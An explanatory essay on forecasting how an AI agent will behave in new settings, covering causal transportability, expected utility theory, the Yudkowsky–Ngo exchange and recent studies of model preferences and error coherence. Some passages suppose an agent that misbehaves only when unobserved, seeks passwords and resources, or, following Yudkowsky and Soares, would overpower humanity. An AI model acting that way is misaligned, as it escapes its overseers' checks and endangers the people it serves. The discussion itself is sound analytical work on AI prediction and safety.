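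Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a square marked S, with an arrow to anything that might work differently in the new setting. In the example, S points to the type of task, because the mix of tasks differs between the two offices. The lack of an arrow from S to success represents the assumption that the agent does equally well on tasks of the same type in both offices. If S pointed to everything, nothing learned at the first office would help at the second.

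Before collecting any data, people can use such a diagram to work out whether a result carries over and, if it does, which measurements they will need. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, set out to do this for any diagram. If the result can't be carried over, a larger trial in the original setting won't help, but a further assumption might, such as that the effects of certain causes add up. People have to draw the diagram themselves, though, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing one for a single population.

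### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Now suppose that the complex tasks at the second office are of a different kind. At the first office, they meant reconciling accounts. At the second, they mean contesting customs charges, and the agent succeeds at only 10% of those. Its real success rate is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

The formula still gives 55%, because the task mix doesn't reflect the change in what "complex" means. The diagram should have had an arrow from S to success. A forecaster who realised this but knew nothing about customs work could say only that the success rate would be between 27% (if the agent failed at every complex task) and 97% (if it failed at none). If the simple tasks had changed too, she couldn't give even that range.

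Sometimes a finer division into types solves the problem. Perhaps half the complex tasks at the first office had all their paperwork and the agent succeeded at 70% of those, while the other half had gaps and it succeeded at 10%. If nine in ten complex tasks at the second office have gaps, the forecast becomes

0.3 × 90% + 0.07 × 70% + 0.63 × 10% = 38%

This works only for the types of task the first office had. It had no customs disputes, so there is no customs-dispute success rate to reweight.

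Reweighting can also go wrong when the difference between two places is harmless. Suppose researchers can't observe how complex a task is, so they use the length of its written description instead. At the first office, the complex tasks are exactly those with long descriptions. At the second, 70% of descriptions are long, but researchers can't tell why from the lengths alone. If the work is harder, the right forecast is 55%. If a manager there requires a long template, the tasks may be no harder than at the first office, in which case the right forecast is 80%.

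Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with an example in which language skills serve as a proxy for unrecorded age. If New Yorkers score differently from people in Los Angeles, they may be older or may learn languages earlier, and only a difference in age changes how well the treatment works. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which can't be answered from the two populations' statistics alone.

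Using a system may also change the cases it handles. Once the agent is in use, clerks at the second office might split big jobs into small ones, so that 60% of tasks are simple instead of 30%. The forecast should then be 70%, but nobody can observe the new mix until the agent is at work. Similarly, in medicine, if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully, fewer of them die, and its predicted death rates start to look too high.

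### The extrapolator's circle

A forecaster wants to use results from the first office because she doesn't know how the agent will do at the second. But to justify using them, she has to know that the agent will do equally well there on each type of task. If she knew that, she might not need the first office's results. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle, and Daniel Steel discussed it at length in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott suggests that many problems in research on language models are also questions about how far a result extends.

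Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why reweighting doesn't escape the circle. Reweighting adjusts only for how common a factor is in each population, but populations can also differ in how strongly the factor acts or in whether it plays the same role at all. For example, extra tutoring may make ordinary lessons more effective at one school because it helps pupils review the material. At another school, classmates may look down on pupils who need tutoring, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse. Someone who knew how tutoring worked only at the first school, and saw that twice as many pupils at the second had tutors, would predict better results there when they should predict worse ones.

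Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms at only a few points, a method he called comparative process tracing. Researchers first learn the chain of causes in the setting they can study. In the new setting, they check only the stages close to the outcome that any effect would have to pass through. If those stages are the same in both settings, they don't have to trace the earlier ones.

His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on food. In experiments it had caused cancer in several animal species, but how strongly depended on how each species breaks it down. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer. Many of them had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer, so doctors couldn't tell whether the toxin was to blame, and they couldn't give it to people in a trial. The toxin does its damage, however, after the liver turns it into a compound that binds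 to DNA, and researchers can look for this binding in human tissue. They can then judge whether people are more like the animals that get cancer from it or the ones that don't.

This escapes the circle, because the evidence from human tissue would be weak without the animal experiments. But Khosrowi points out that it worked when people had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, and the question was what had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually want to predict the effects of a policy that hasn't yet been tried in their population. They then have nothing to trace, and the features that matter, such as how people will react, may not show until afterwards. Khosrowi doubts that the statistics economists prefer can establish in advance that two populations are similar enough, and suggests that economists also consider qualitative evidence.

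The shipping company is in the policymakers' position, because the agent hasn't worked there yet. Its manager can still find out some things in advance, such as whether invoices arrive as scans and how clerks deal with a missing total. But biologists have studied livers for a long time and know roughly where species tend to differ, while nobody has a comparable account of how an agent gets from reading an invoice to making an entry.

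### Why a project that worked in India failed in Bangladesh

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Cartwright (2012) doubts that results carry over as often as policymakers assume. She distinguishes "it works somewhere", which a good trial can show, from "it will work for us", which a government needs to know.

Her main case is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health measures with teaching pregnant women how to nourish their children. It covered areas with a rural population of about nine million. Malnutrition fell, and evaluators at the World Bank attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. The bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it, although carers in the project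 areas generally knew more about looking after children.

Cartwright explains how this can happen with a simple equation for an outcome Y:

Y = a + bX + W

X is the policy, and a and W stand for everything that affects the outcome independently of it. A randomised trial measures the average of b, which is how much difference the policy makes. People tend to treat b as a fixed number, but it depends on what Cartwright calls the support team, meaning all the other things that have to be in place for the policy to work. A mother who knows what her child should eat can't act on it if somebody else in the household buys and shares out the food. If lessons add 1 kg to a child's weight when the mother decides and nothing when she doesn't, a trial in a region where 80% of mothers decide will find an average gain of 0.8 kg. Where only 10% do, the same lessons will add 0.1 kg. (These numbers are invented.)

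Reweighting could handle that if researchers knew which factor mattered, but Cartwright thinks they often don't. Her example is an American experiment that helped families move out of public housing. Its researchers said their results applied only to families with similar homes, similar motives for moving and so on. She calls the list a potpourri and asks why it leaves out where the cities were.

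Cartwright also has a more basic doubt, that the equation may hold only where a particular set of institutions and habits produces it. It may stop holding when a government acts on it, because people adjust. She compares societies to three toasters she found on sale in Oxford for between £41 and £158. All three make toast, but they presumably have different parts inside, so knowing how one works doesn't tell a repairer how to fix the next. Anyone who thinks two populations are more alike than two toasters needs evidence. Cartwright (2011) had earlier drawn a similar contrast between electrons and cane toads. She wrote that "causality is dicey", whereas one good experiment can establish the charge of every electron, and the colour of a bird sometimes carries over to others of its kind.

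Her examples show that a success may not carry over, but a few well-chosen failures can't show how often this happens. They do rightly put the burden of proof on whoever expects a success to carry over, since the World Bank would have needed a reason to expect success in Bangladesh even if nine projects out of ten carried over.

Part of the remedy is to describe the cause more abstractly. Rol and Cartwright (2012) argue in *Warranting the use of causal claims* that researchers often describe what worked too concretely for the claim to hold elsewhere. "Teach mothers about nutrition" may be true in one region and false in the next, while "teach whoever decides what the child eats" might be true in both. The second claim is more general but less precise, because it doesn't specify who decides. An official can find that out by asking a few families.

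### What each remedy needs from the new setting

All of these remedies require some information about the new setting. They differ in how much they require and whether anyone can get it in time.

| Remedy | Needed from the new setting | Available before the system goes into use? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and adjusting the model locally | Its predictions and the real outcomes | Only if it can run without affecting anyone |
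| Reweighting | The share of each type of case | Yes, unless using the system changes the shares |
| Comparing mechanisms | Evidence about the stages that any effect must pass through | Sometimes |
| Checking the support team | Whether each necessary factor is present | Usually, if somebody knows what to look for |

Of the four, only local testing measures the result directly. The other three also require an assumption, for example that the agent does as well on customs disputes as on other complex tasks. More data from the old setting can't confirm that assumption. Andrews and colleagues' forecast interval for transfer error requires no data from the new setting, only results from many other settings of the same sort.

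Hospitals can test a model locally with little risk by running it silently, so that it scores patients but staff don't see the scores. The sepsis model was running this way when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. The shipping company could do the same by giving the agent copies of a month's invoices while clerks continued to enter the originals. It would learn that the failure rate was 6%, not 2%, without having to extrapolate from the old firm. But a silent run can't show how carefully clerks will check entries once they rely on the agent. A single month also probably won't include a forged message from the finance director, so the company would still have to predict what the agent will do when one arrives.

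## Whether general theories of agents predict anything definite

If no test has covered a forged message from the finance director, the shipping company's manager needs some general idea of how agents behave. A theory that applied to every agent, human or artificial, would provide one. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often use expected utility theory, which economists tested on lotteries. Applied to any agent that ranks outcomes, it is about as general as a theory of agents can be, but its critics doubt that it is definite enough to predict what a particular AI system will do.

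### Why findings need a theory

In 2019 the behavioural scientists Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued that psychology was in trouble partly because it lacked general theories. Many published results had failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, and psychologists mostly blamed bad statistics. Muthukrishna and Henrich agreed about the statistics, but they thought that better methods would only make separate findings more reliable. One famous experiment, for example, reported that students walked more slowly after being reminded of old people. Even if this held up among American students, nobody could say whether to expect it among Japanese pensioners, because it didn't follow from any wider theory. They compared doing research without such a theory to predicting where a planet will be from where it was last time.

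Physicists were in a better position in 2011, when an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. They suspected a mistake at once because the result contradicted special relativity, and they later traced it to faulty equipment.

Muthukrishna and Henrich's example of a good theory is that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that natural selection has shaped how they learn from one another. Mathematical models built on this idea predict that people copy a majority more often than its size alone would suggest. If 60% of a psychologist's colleagues use one of two statistics programs, she should have a more than 60% chance of adopting it. This tendency should be stronger when there are more programs, since 60% agreement is more striking among six options than between two. Experiments found both patterns, though people needed a somewhat larger majority than the models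 implied.

So a theory can cover many settings and still predict the shape of a curve before anyone collects data. But this is one success, and Muthukrishna and Henrich chose it from their own field. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that psychology's main problem is that too many different theories fit the same data, and that putting theories into mathematics doesn't fix this. Omar's data had the same problem, because handwriting and odd payment terms both fitted it.

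### Predicting from beliefs and goals

People use a general theory of agents every day. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls it the intentional stance and compares it with two other ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from the thing's physical make-up, as a chemist does, or assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

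Predictions from Dennett's intentional stance leave out a lot of detail. Dennett said the stance can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but it can make us confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. In chess, it may narrow dozens of legal moves to about half a dozen sensible ones.

In return, a general theory of agents can predict a long way ahead. Dennett imagined a contest between a human and a Martian who predicts everything from physics. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate the path of every vehicle on the way, including one that the husband brakes to avoid. The human can ignore these details because a driver who wants to get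 home will deal with whatever is in his way.

The method can also be uninformative. Dennett pointed out that we could treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

We avoid this with people by starting from a familiar list of desires, such as survival, comfort and food. We have no such list for AI systems. We know what developers trained an agent to do, but a forecaster often wants to find out whether it ended up with the goals they intended.

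### Expected utility

Expected utility theory makes the same idea mathematical. An agent's utility function U gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an action is

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where P is the probability that the agent gives to an outcome if it takes that action. The theory says that the agent takes the action with the highest total.

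Suppose the accounts agent gets a message asking it to change a supplier's bank details, and thinks there is a 95% chance that the message is genuine. It gives a utility of 10 to paying the supplier on time, 9 to checking with a clerk first and paying a day late, and −1,000 to paying a thief. Changing the details has an expected utility of

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5

Checking is worth 9, so the agent checks. It would change the details without checking only if it were more than 99.9% sure the message was genuine.

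The usual argument for the theory is that agents who violate it waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, someone can sell it C, then B, then A again, leaving it three pennies poorer and willing to repeat the same trades. Economists call this a money pump. An agent with a utility function can't be exploited this way, because its preferences would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

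### The demand for advance predictions

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in a long text chat about how much one can predict about future AI from this theory. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that AI systems much more capable than people would probably be disastrous. Part of his reason is that a system able to solve many new and difficult problems will, in effect, be weighing outcomes and steering towards the ones it ranks highest. He thought this pattern would carry over to new kinds of mind because it is so simple. Human brains evolved on the savanna, and the same brains went on to build rockets that reached the moon.

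Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. He argued that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected areas, so if expected utility theory was deep, it should have led to new claims that people could check. His more practical reason for asking was that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and he thought testing predictions was about the only reliable protection against this.

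Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are everywhere but look too obvious to count. It predicts that people want some things more than others, do what they expect will get them what they want, and look for ways round regulations that stop them making money. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Without evolution, animals would have no reason to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills, yet a sceptic calls the prediction common sense. He offered one prediction about AI, that a large network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability, and divide limited resources between its plans accordingly.

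Yudkowsky is right that a theory can gain support from facts people already knew, if those facts really follow from the theory and would have been surprising without it. But Ngo worried about whether people can correctly work out what a theory implies, and pointed out that plenty of people have misapplied evolutionary psychology. It's hard to check whether somebody has correctly derived "advanced AI will be disastrous" from "agents weigh outcomes". A record of correct predictions would be some evidence that they can make such derivations correctly.

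Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, but had to reason without them. He thought there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said that political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions without a formal theory. He also allowed for surprises, which he wouldn't do if someone showed him a perpetual motion machine.

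Earlier in the chat, Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed a forecast that went wrong. Yudkowsky's early writings said a lot about AI systems that would become powerful by improving themselves. Then deep learning produced powerful systems mainly through larger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky said that this hadn't refuted his argument about self-improvement, which was about something that hadn't happened yet. Ngo answered that using the argument as a forecast had required the further premise that nothing else would come first and make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises out loud. So a forecaster can rely on a theory that is true of its own subject and still be wrong about what will happen.

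Yudkowsky does give credit for advance predictions. In another conversation with Ngo, he discussed GPT-3, a language model that was surprisingly capable when it came out in 2020. He counted it as some evidence for the views of a researcher he called Dario, because Dario seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it".

### The bacterium that shouldn't waste energy

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, took up Ngo's challenge in the comments. His example was a bacterium that can turn chemical A into B and B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings sometimes contain too much A and sometimes too much B. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the bacterium would shut one of them down.

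The theory extends this to a whole network of reactions. It predicts that we can give every chemical a value v, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the bacterium suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, E, and that turning B back into A gives none back. If both reactions are running, then

v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(E) and v(A) ≥ v(B)

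Adding these gives v(E) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worthless. The same sum rules out longer loops, such as A to B to C and back to A, which are much harder to spot by common sense.

Probabilities become relevant when an organism stores something for later. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 10 in a famine and 1 in times of plenty. If an animal treats a unit as worth 2.8 today, it is acting as though famine has a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The theory predicts that the same 20% will also explain how much it stores of everything else.

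Wentworth made these predictions without having seen any experiments on the question. He expected some exceptions. For instance, cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly to a signal, and his simple version of the theory doesn't account for the value of speed. He added that if a bacterium did run a wasteful loop, biologists would probably find that it had a use they hadn't understood.

Another commenter suspected that no observation could count against the theory if a failed prediction only means that the organism must have some further purpose. Wentworth replied that the further purpose is itself a prediction, so if biologists look into the anomaly and find no such purpose, that counts heavily against the theory. For example, biologists proposed in the 1970s that bumblebees run a loop of this kind in their flight muscles to warm themselves up, and researchers can test this by measuring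 how much heat the loop gives off.

Others in the discussion compared the theory to thermodynamics. A heat engine that runs between a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of the heat into work. If an inventor claimed 60%, a physicist would rightly look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, although enough engines with no hidden source would eventually change her mind.

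This is a good defence of thermodynamics, and a fairly good one of Wentworth's bacterium, but it is much weaker for AI systems. Physicists can measure temperature and the heat that goes in. Biologists can measure energy use and know roughly what natural selection favours. Both can therefore look for the missing item without assuming the theory. If an AI agent acts against the goal we attributed to it, we can always suggest another goal, but we don't yet have a reliable way to check whether the agent has it. Ngo made a related point about the burden of proof. People have also offered grand theories that connect advanced AI with capitalism or cultural evolution, and anyone who accepts one such theory until somebody refutes it will have to accept the others too.

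### What the theory rules out for one agent

How much expected utility theory says about the accounts agent depends on what the forecaster adds to it.

| What the forecaster assumes | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises the expected utility of something | Nothing | Everything |
| It has a fixed ranking of a known list of outcomes | Circular choices, and taking a smaller chance of a preferred outcome when a larger one is free | Which outcomes it prefers |
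| It wants to pay suppliers on time and avoid paying thieves, with the utilities given above | Changing the details while less than 99.9% sure | How sure it is |
| It also thinks the message is 95% likely to be genuine | Changing the details without checking | How it words its question to the clerk |

The harsh judgment in the first row is justified because, whatever the agent does, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that series of actions and 0 to every other. In the same way, we could explain why Dennett's lectern stays put by saying that it wants to stay there.

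The second row rules out far more than it seems to. An agent choosing between each pair of three outcomes could answer in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, two of which are circular. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to answer, of which only 3.6 million fit a ranking. The theory therefore excludes all but about one pattern in ten million, which gives it a great deal of content in Popper's sense. Yet the manager can't use it to predict whether the agent would rather check with a clerk or clear its inbox. Once she has seen the agent choose A over B and B over C, she can predict that it will choose A over C, but she learns nothing about an outcome it has never been offered.

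The last two rows give her what she wants, but most of the prediction comes from the utilities and probabilities, which she had to supply. If the agent cares only about clearing its inbox by six o'clock, the same theory predicts that it will change the bank details straight away. (Knowing that an agent is good at pursuing many different goals also limits how it can choose, and there are theorems about how much.)

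### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Researchers can test the second row. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. If a model answered at random, a quarter of its choices among three outcomes would be circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Larger models also gave gambles values closer to the average utility of their prizes, as the theory requires.

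The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence that a language model's stated preferences aren't just noise. But a system can rank options consistently without having the goal of bringing any of them about. For example, a system that always chose whichever option came first in the alphabet would never give circular answers, but we wouldn't expect it to act to bring about the options it chose.

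Some of the findings also fit the theory less well than the researchers' summary suggests. They found that GPT-4o, and larger models in general, discount future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. An agent that discounts this way usually changes its preferences as the payments get closer. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.5t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,400 in a month, because $1,400 / 1.5 is only $933. If both payments are pushed back a year, it prefers the $1,400, which is worth $187 to it against $143 for the $1,000. If it still discounts in the same way when the year is up, it will switch to the $1,000. An agent like this has no single utility function that holds from one month to the next.

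Most of this evidence consists of stated preferences, where a model says which outcome it would prefer and nothing depends on the answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead uses models' choices between real tasks. It mentions another 2026 study that compared the two kinds of preference and found only moderate consistency. Models can also be inconsistent when they judge someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to quantify a person's preferences about flights, hotels and apartments, such as how much the person would pay. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could account for. That doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models only which of two things they themselves preferred. But an office agent that books travel has to make the kind of judgements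 Ford and colleagues tested.

### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings predict what seven models do in other situations. They first fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for.

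The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there was no clear effect. The models had room to do better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, and 61.2% when it called them "world-class" rather than "skilled". What the sponsor would fund also affected their work. When the cause was plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work for a competition with no cause attached.

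This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat fitted utilities as goals. An agent that cared about an outcome, and could bring it about by doing better work, should have done better work. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, though harmful causes did affect their work, which makes that less likely. They may also have learned during training to hold back on anything that looks harmful, without weighing up consequences. None of the seven models was among the strongest from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. A utility function fitted in one setting can therefore be precise and accurate there, carry over to some other settings and fail in others.

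### Whether errors are systematic or random

If an AI system consistently pursues a goal, its mistakes should have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by asking the same model the same question at least 30 times. They split its errors into bias and variance, where variance is how much the answers differ from one try to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They called the share of the total error due to variance "error-incoherence".

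The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the attempts were about equally accurate. When asked the same question about being disconnected several times, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

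A reply on an online forum, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this measure has little to do with whether a system is dangerous. A model that rarely makes mistakes could be rated highly incoherent if those mistakes were random, while a rock would be rated perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

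A calculation strengthens the objection. Suppose an agent faces the same forged message 100 times, checks with a clerk 90 times and pays the thief 10 times. If we score each payment to the thief as 1 and each check as 0, the average score is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 90%. The figure would be the same whether the agent slipped at random or paid the thief deliberately whenever it judged that nobody was watching. To tell these apart, the manager would need to know what the ten payments had in common.

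The effect of model size was also mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. In another family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions, according to the forum reply. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's agents fail. The finding about long reasoning is stronger, and it matters for long jobs. Hägele and colleagues could reduce variance by averaging many answers to the same question, but an agent can't repeat an action such as sending a payment and average the results.

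### Foreseeing the outcome without the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the path to it. They think this applies to AI systems far more capable than people. They claim that such a system would defeat humanity, but they don't claim to know how.

The general point is correct, and it applies to the chess program AlphaZero's wins and to the bottle of wine that Dennett's human predicted. In both cases, though, the forecaster knows the goal, and the agent corrects its course when something goes wrong. If the husband's errors accumulated at every junction, as variance can over a long series of actions, nobody could predict where he would end up. A chess program also has a long record of games, whereas nobody has observed an AI system of the kind the book describes.

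Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone will know the goals of such a system. They argue that this hardly matters, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people in the way. This would produce a definite forecast from an unknown goal, but it needs a premise about which goals training is likely to produce, and expected utility theory doesn't contain one. An accounts agent that wanted to make as much money as possible would have much more use for the company's passwords than one that wanted only to finish today's invoices and stop. Both maximise expected utility, and they might have entered the first firm's 5,000 invoices in exactly the same way.

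## How far past behaviour fixes what an agent will do in a new environment

An observer who sees only an agent's finished invoices can't tell whether it wants money or only wants to finish its work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an easier case, where the observer knows the agent's goal, has unlimited data on its behaviour in one environment, and can trust that it understood that environment correctly. They prove that even this observer often can't predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because agents with the same record of behaviour can hold different beliefs about cause and effect.

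### What the observer may assume

The proof represents an agent's beliefs as a structural causal model. The model has a set of variables, a rule that sets each variable's value from other variables and hidden factors, and probabilities for the hidden factors. In a model of Omar's invoices, one rule might make an entry wrong whenever the invoice is handwritten and the scan is smudged. The smudges are a hidden factor because nobody records them.

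An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the shipping company has a typist copy out every invoice before the agent sees it. In the model, we replace the rule that decides which invoices are handwritten with the value "typed". Looking only at invoices that arrived typed is different, because those may come from bigger suppliers whose invoices are easier for other reasons.

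For Bellot and colleagues, an AI system only has to act as though it contained such a model, as with Dennett's intentional stance. They make two assumptions. The first, which they call grounding, is that the agent is right about what each of its actions leads to, and how often, in the environment where people observed it. If a treatment cures 40% of patients there, the agent believes that it cures 40%. They think this is reasonable for an agent trained by trial and error in that environment. The second assumption is that the agent takes whichever action it believes has the highest expected utility. Utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see, such as 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not.

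### Two sets of beliefs that fit every patient

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and whose goal is for patients to recover. It has a record of each patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody can see which kind a patient is. Treatment 0 cures two of the kinds and treatment 1 cures three, so the system prescribes treatment 1.

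Now a clinic wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two models the agent might have, with recovery marked as 1 and no recovery as 0.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Treatment 0, no drug | Treatment 1, no drug | Model A: treatment 0 with drug | Model A: treatment 1 with drug | Model B: treatment 0 with drug | Model B: treatment 1 with drug |
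|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models give identical results for patients without the drug, so no amount of data on those patients can distinguish them. Their results are also the same for kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 even without the drug. They differ only for the other three kinds, which nobody has observed at a blood pressure of 1. With model A, the agent expects a success rate of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1. With model B, it expects 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0.

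Doctors could test the second drug to learn how the patients actually respond, but that wouldn't settle the question, because the agent acts on what it believes and hasn't seen these patients on the drug.

### When the record rules out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. To rule out an action, she has to show that some alternative looks better in every model that fits the record.

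In the example, she knows that 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 without the drug. Treatment 1 cured all of them, so the agent must expect it to cure at least 0.4 of the patients on the drug. The remaining 0.6 might all recover or all fail, so it could expect anything up to 1. Treatment 0 cured half of the same 40%, so the agent could expect anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The preference gap is how much better the agent thinks one treatment is than the other, and the smallest values it could take are

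treatment 1 minus treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

treatment 0 minus treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Model B produces the first of these. Model A gives only −0.6 for the second, which would reach −0.8 only if the agent believed that treatment 1 cures everyone on the drug and treatment 0 cures only kind 4.

The observer could rule out treatment 0 if the first figure were positive, and treatment 1 if the second were. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either. The record still narrows the range of each gap, which could be as low as −1 with no data.

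The paper's first theorem extends this calculation to any number of actions, and to agents that see something about the case before they choose, such as whether the patient feels dizzy. Call what the agent sees the context, and the value that the intervention imposes the condition. For each action d, let q(d) be the share of observed cases that had both the context and the condition, m(d) the average utility in those cases, and r(d) the share of all cases that lacked the condition. The observer can rule out an action e if and only if there is another action d for which

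m(d)q(d) / (q(d) + r(d)) − (m(e)q(e) + r(e)) / (q(e) + r(e)) > 0

The first fraction is the least the agent could expect from d, and the second is the most it could expect from e. She can rule out an action when the most the agent could expect from it is less than the least the agent could expect from some alternative.

If the choice of action doesn't affect the context or the condition, q and r are the same for every action, and the test becomes

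m(d) − m(e) > r/q

In the example there is no context, so r/q is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so nothing the observer saw among these patients could have ruled out a treatment. If blood pressure had been 1 in 80% of the patients, r/q would have been 0.25, and the difference of 0.5 she saw (1 against 0.5) would have ruled out treatment 0. Common conditions are easier to predict because they leave fewer cases about which the agent could believe anything.

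A rare context makes prediction harder. Suppose 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, only 5% of those patients felt dizzy, and the agent is choosing for a dizzy patient. Then q is 0.045 and r is 0.1, so r/q is about 2.2 and she again can't rule anything out. The agent might believe that the drug will make all the other patients dizzy too.

A rare condition matters in this way only if something new brings it about. If the finance director sometimes writes to the accounts agent, the agent's record shows how it treats her messages, and it will presumably treat the next one the same way. A thief who puts her name on a message has intervened on the name. An agent that doesn't notice will respond as it usually does to her messages, but the theorem is about an agent that takes the change into account. If 1% of past messages carried the director's name, r/q is 99, and the record can't rule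 out any response from an agent that knows someone else may have added her name.

### What narrows the range and what widens it

Observing the agent in more environments can help. Suppose a new clinic fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that 70% of the patients on record already had the right blood pressure and 70%, independently, had the right diet. Only 49% had both, which is less than half, so the observer can't rule out anything. Suppose the agent has also worked, and is grounded, at a clinic where everyone had to follow that diet and 70% had the right blood pressure. Only the blood pressure has to match, so a difference in success rates of more than 0.3/0.7, or 43 percentage points, is enough to rule something out. Bellot and colleagues proved that data from such an environment never make the bounds looser.

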